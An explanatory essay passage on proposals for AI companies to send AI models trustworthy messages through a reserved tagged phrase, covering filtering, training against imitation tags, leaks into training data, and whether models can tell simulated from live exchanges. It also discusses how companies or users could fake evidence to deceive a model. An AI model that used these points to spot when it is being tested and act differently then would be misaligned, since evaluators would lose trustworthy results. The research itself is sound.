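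Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into rules that an AI company could adopt. Under the draft, the company's promise covers only text between a pair of tags. Forethought presents it as a rough research note meant to start discussion.

Both proposals are mainly about deals. But a company could also use the text between the tags to tell the model the date and that a person is reading its replies. This would help only if the model knows the phrase, no one but the company can use it, and the company never uses it falsely, including in training.

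Finnveden suggests that companies announce the phrase publicly so that later models read about it in pretraining. Forethought is less sure about publishing the exact tags, because doing so gives models more evidence that the policy exists but also lets liars copy them. The draft also proposes that the company train its models to tell the real tags from close imitations, such as the same tags with different spacing or capitals.

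If users could type the phrase, a model would have no more reason to trust it than any other claim to be honest. Both proposals therefore have software remove it from what users send, and the draft lets only a few designated employees insert it. Presumably the company would also have to remove it from web pages and other search results. A user could still tell a model that some other phrase was the real one, and Finnveden suggests training models to doubt such claims. A company also can't filter what reaches copies of a model running on other people's computers. The draft requires that, if enforcement is weak, the company train its models to understand that.

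Keeping falsehoods away from the phrase in training is the hardest condition to meet for a claim about live exchanges. Both proposals allow falsehoods next to the phrase in pretraining, because people will discuss the phrase online in documents that also contain mistakes. The draft makes another exception for models that the company has to attack with every kind of input, as long as the company trains those models not to rely on the tags.

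Neither exception covers a statement that was true when the company made it. Suppose an employee puts "this exchange is live" between the tags while the driver is waiting. If the company later trains a model on the transcript, the new model reads the same words when nobody is waiting. The words are now false, though the company has not lied. This is more likely under the draft, which calls for companies to include logs of the tags' use in pretraining as evidence that they follow the policy. As with any other cue, each stored copy makes the phrase a weaker sign that an exchange is live.

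The company could remove tagged statements from its transcripts before training, though it would then lose some of that evidence. Or it could tag only dated statements, such as "a person was reading these replies on the morning of 3 May". The model would still have to work out the current date, and Gemini's trouble with dates suggests this isn't always easy.

Even when everything works, the phrase only guarantees that the company isn't deceiving the model on purpose. The company could honestly report that a person is reading the replies when the reader is actually another company's software. It also can't vouch for what a user says about the bridge. Finnveden suggests letting users who want to show they are honest use the phrase if they agree to have their messages checked for lies. That might discourage jokes about barriers, but whoever checks the messages probably hasn't seen the bridge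 either.

### Evidence that the policy is real

A model also needs reason to believe that the company has such a policy. A dishonest company could write a convincing policy, make up reports of following it, and train a model on both. Forethought concedes that, from the model's point of view, companies could fake the evidence.

Cryptography lets people prove that they hold a secret number without revealing it, so a model could accept only messages from somebody who passed this check. But Finnveden doesn't know of a method that a language model could carry out by itself. The model would need a separate program to do the calculation, and the company could fake that program's output, as the simulator faked the certificate that Mythos 5 accepted as real.

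Finnveden and Forethought instead hope that the amount of evidence will be convincing. If a company announces its policy early, people will write about it for years, and these discussions will be in later models' pretraining data. Both suggest that an advanced model might recognize the discussions as genuine, or might think it unlikely that a company would go to the trouble of inventing them. Finnveden adds that the company could let a model search the internet for the evidence. A determined deceiver could pause the model after each search and write a page to match, but this would take more work than preparing a fixed set of documents.

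The experiments give only limited support to the idea that models can tell when an exchange is live. Claude models were close to chance at telling simulated programming sessions from real ones, and most of the models in AISI's security exercises took invented websites to be real more often than not. Gemini made the opposite mistake, taking real news to be invented. Newer models may be better at this, but Astra's results can't show it without a comparison with real tools.

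It is more plausible that a large fake would be too much trouble. A single programming session is easy to invent. To fake a public policy, a company would have to produce years of news stories, arguments and complaints that agreed with each other and with the rest of the training text, and remove the real pages that contradicted them. Many employees would have to know about it. A company that only wanted to mislead a model about one conversation could do so far more easily by leaving out the phrase.

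A company could also adopt the policy sincerely and break it later. The draft tries to prevent this with a log of every use, quarterly public reports, and protection for employees who reveal violations. It also forbids the company from removing reports of violations from the pretraining text. An employee who doubts a quarterly report can check the log, and a journalist can ask the employee. But the model learns what they found only if the company leaves it in the training text or lets the model search for it.
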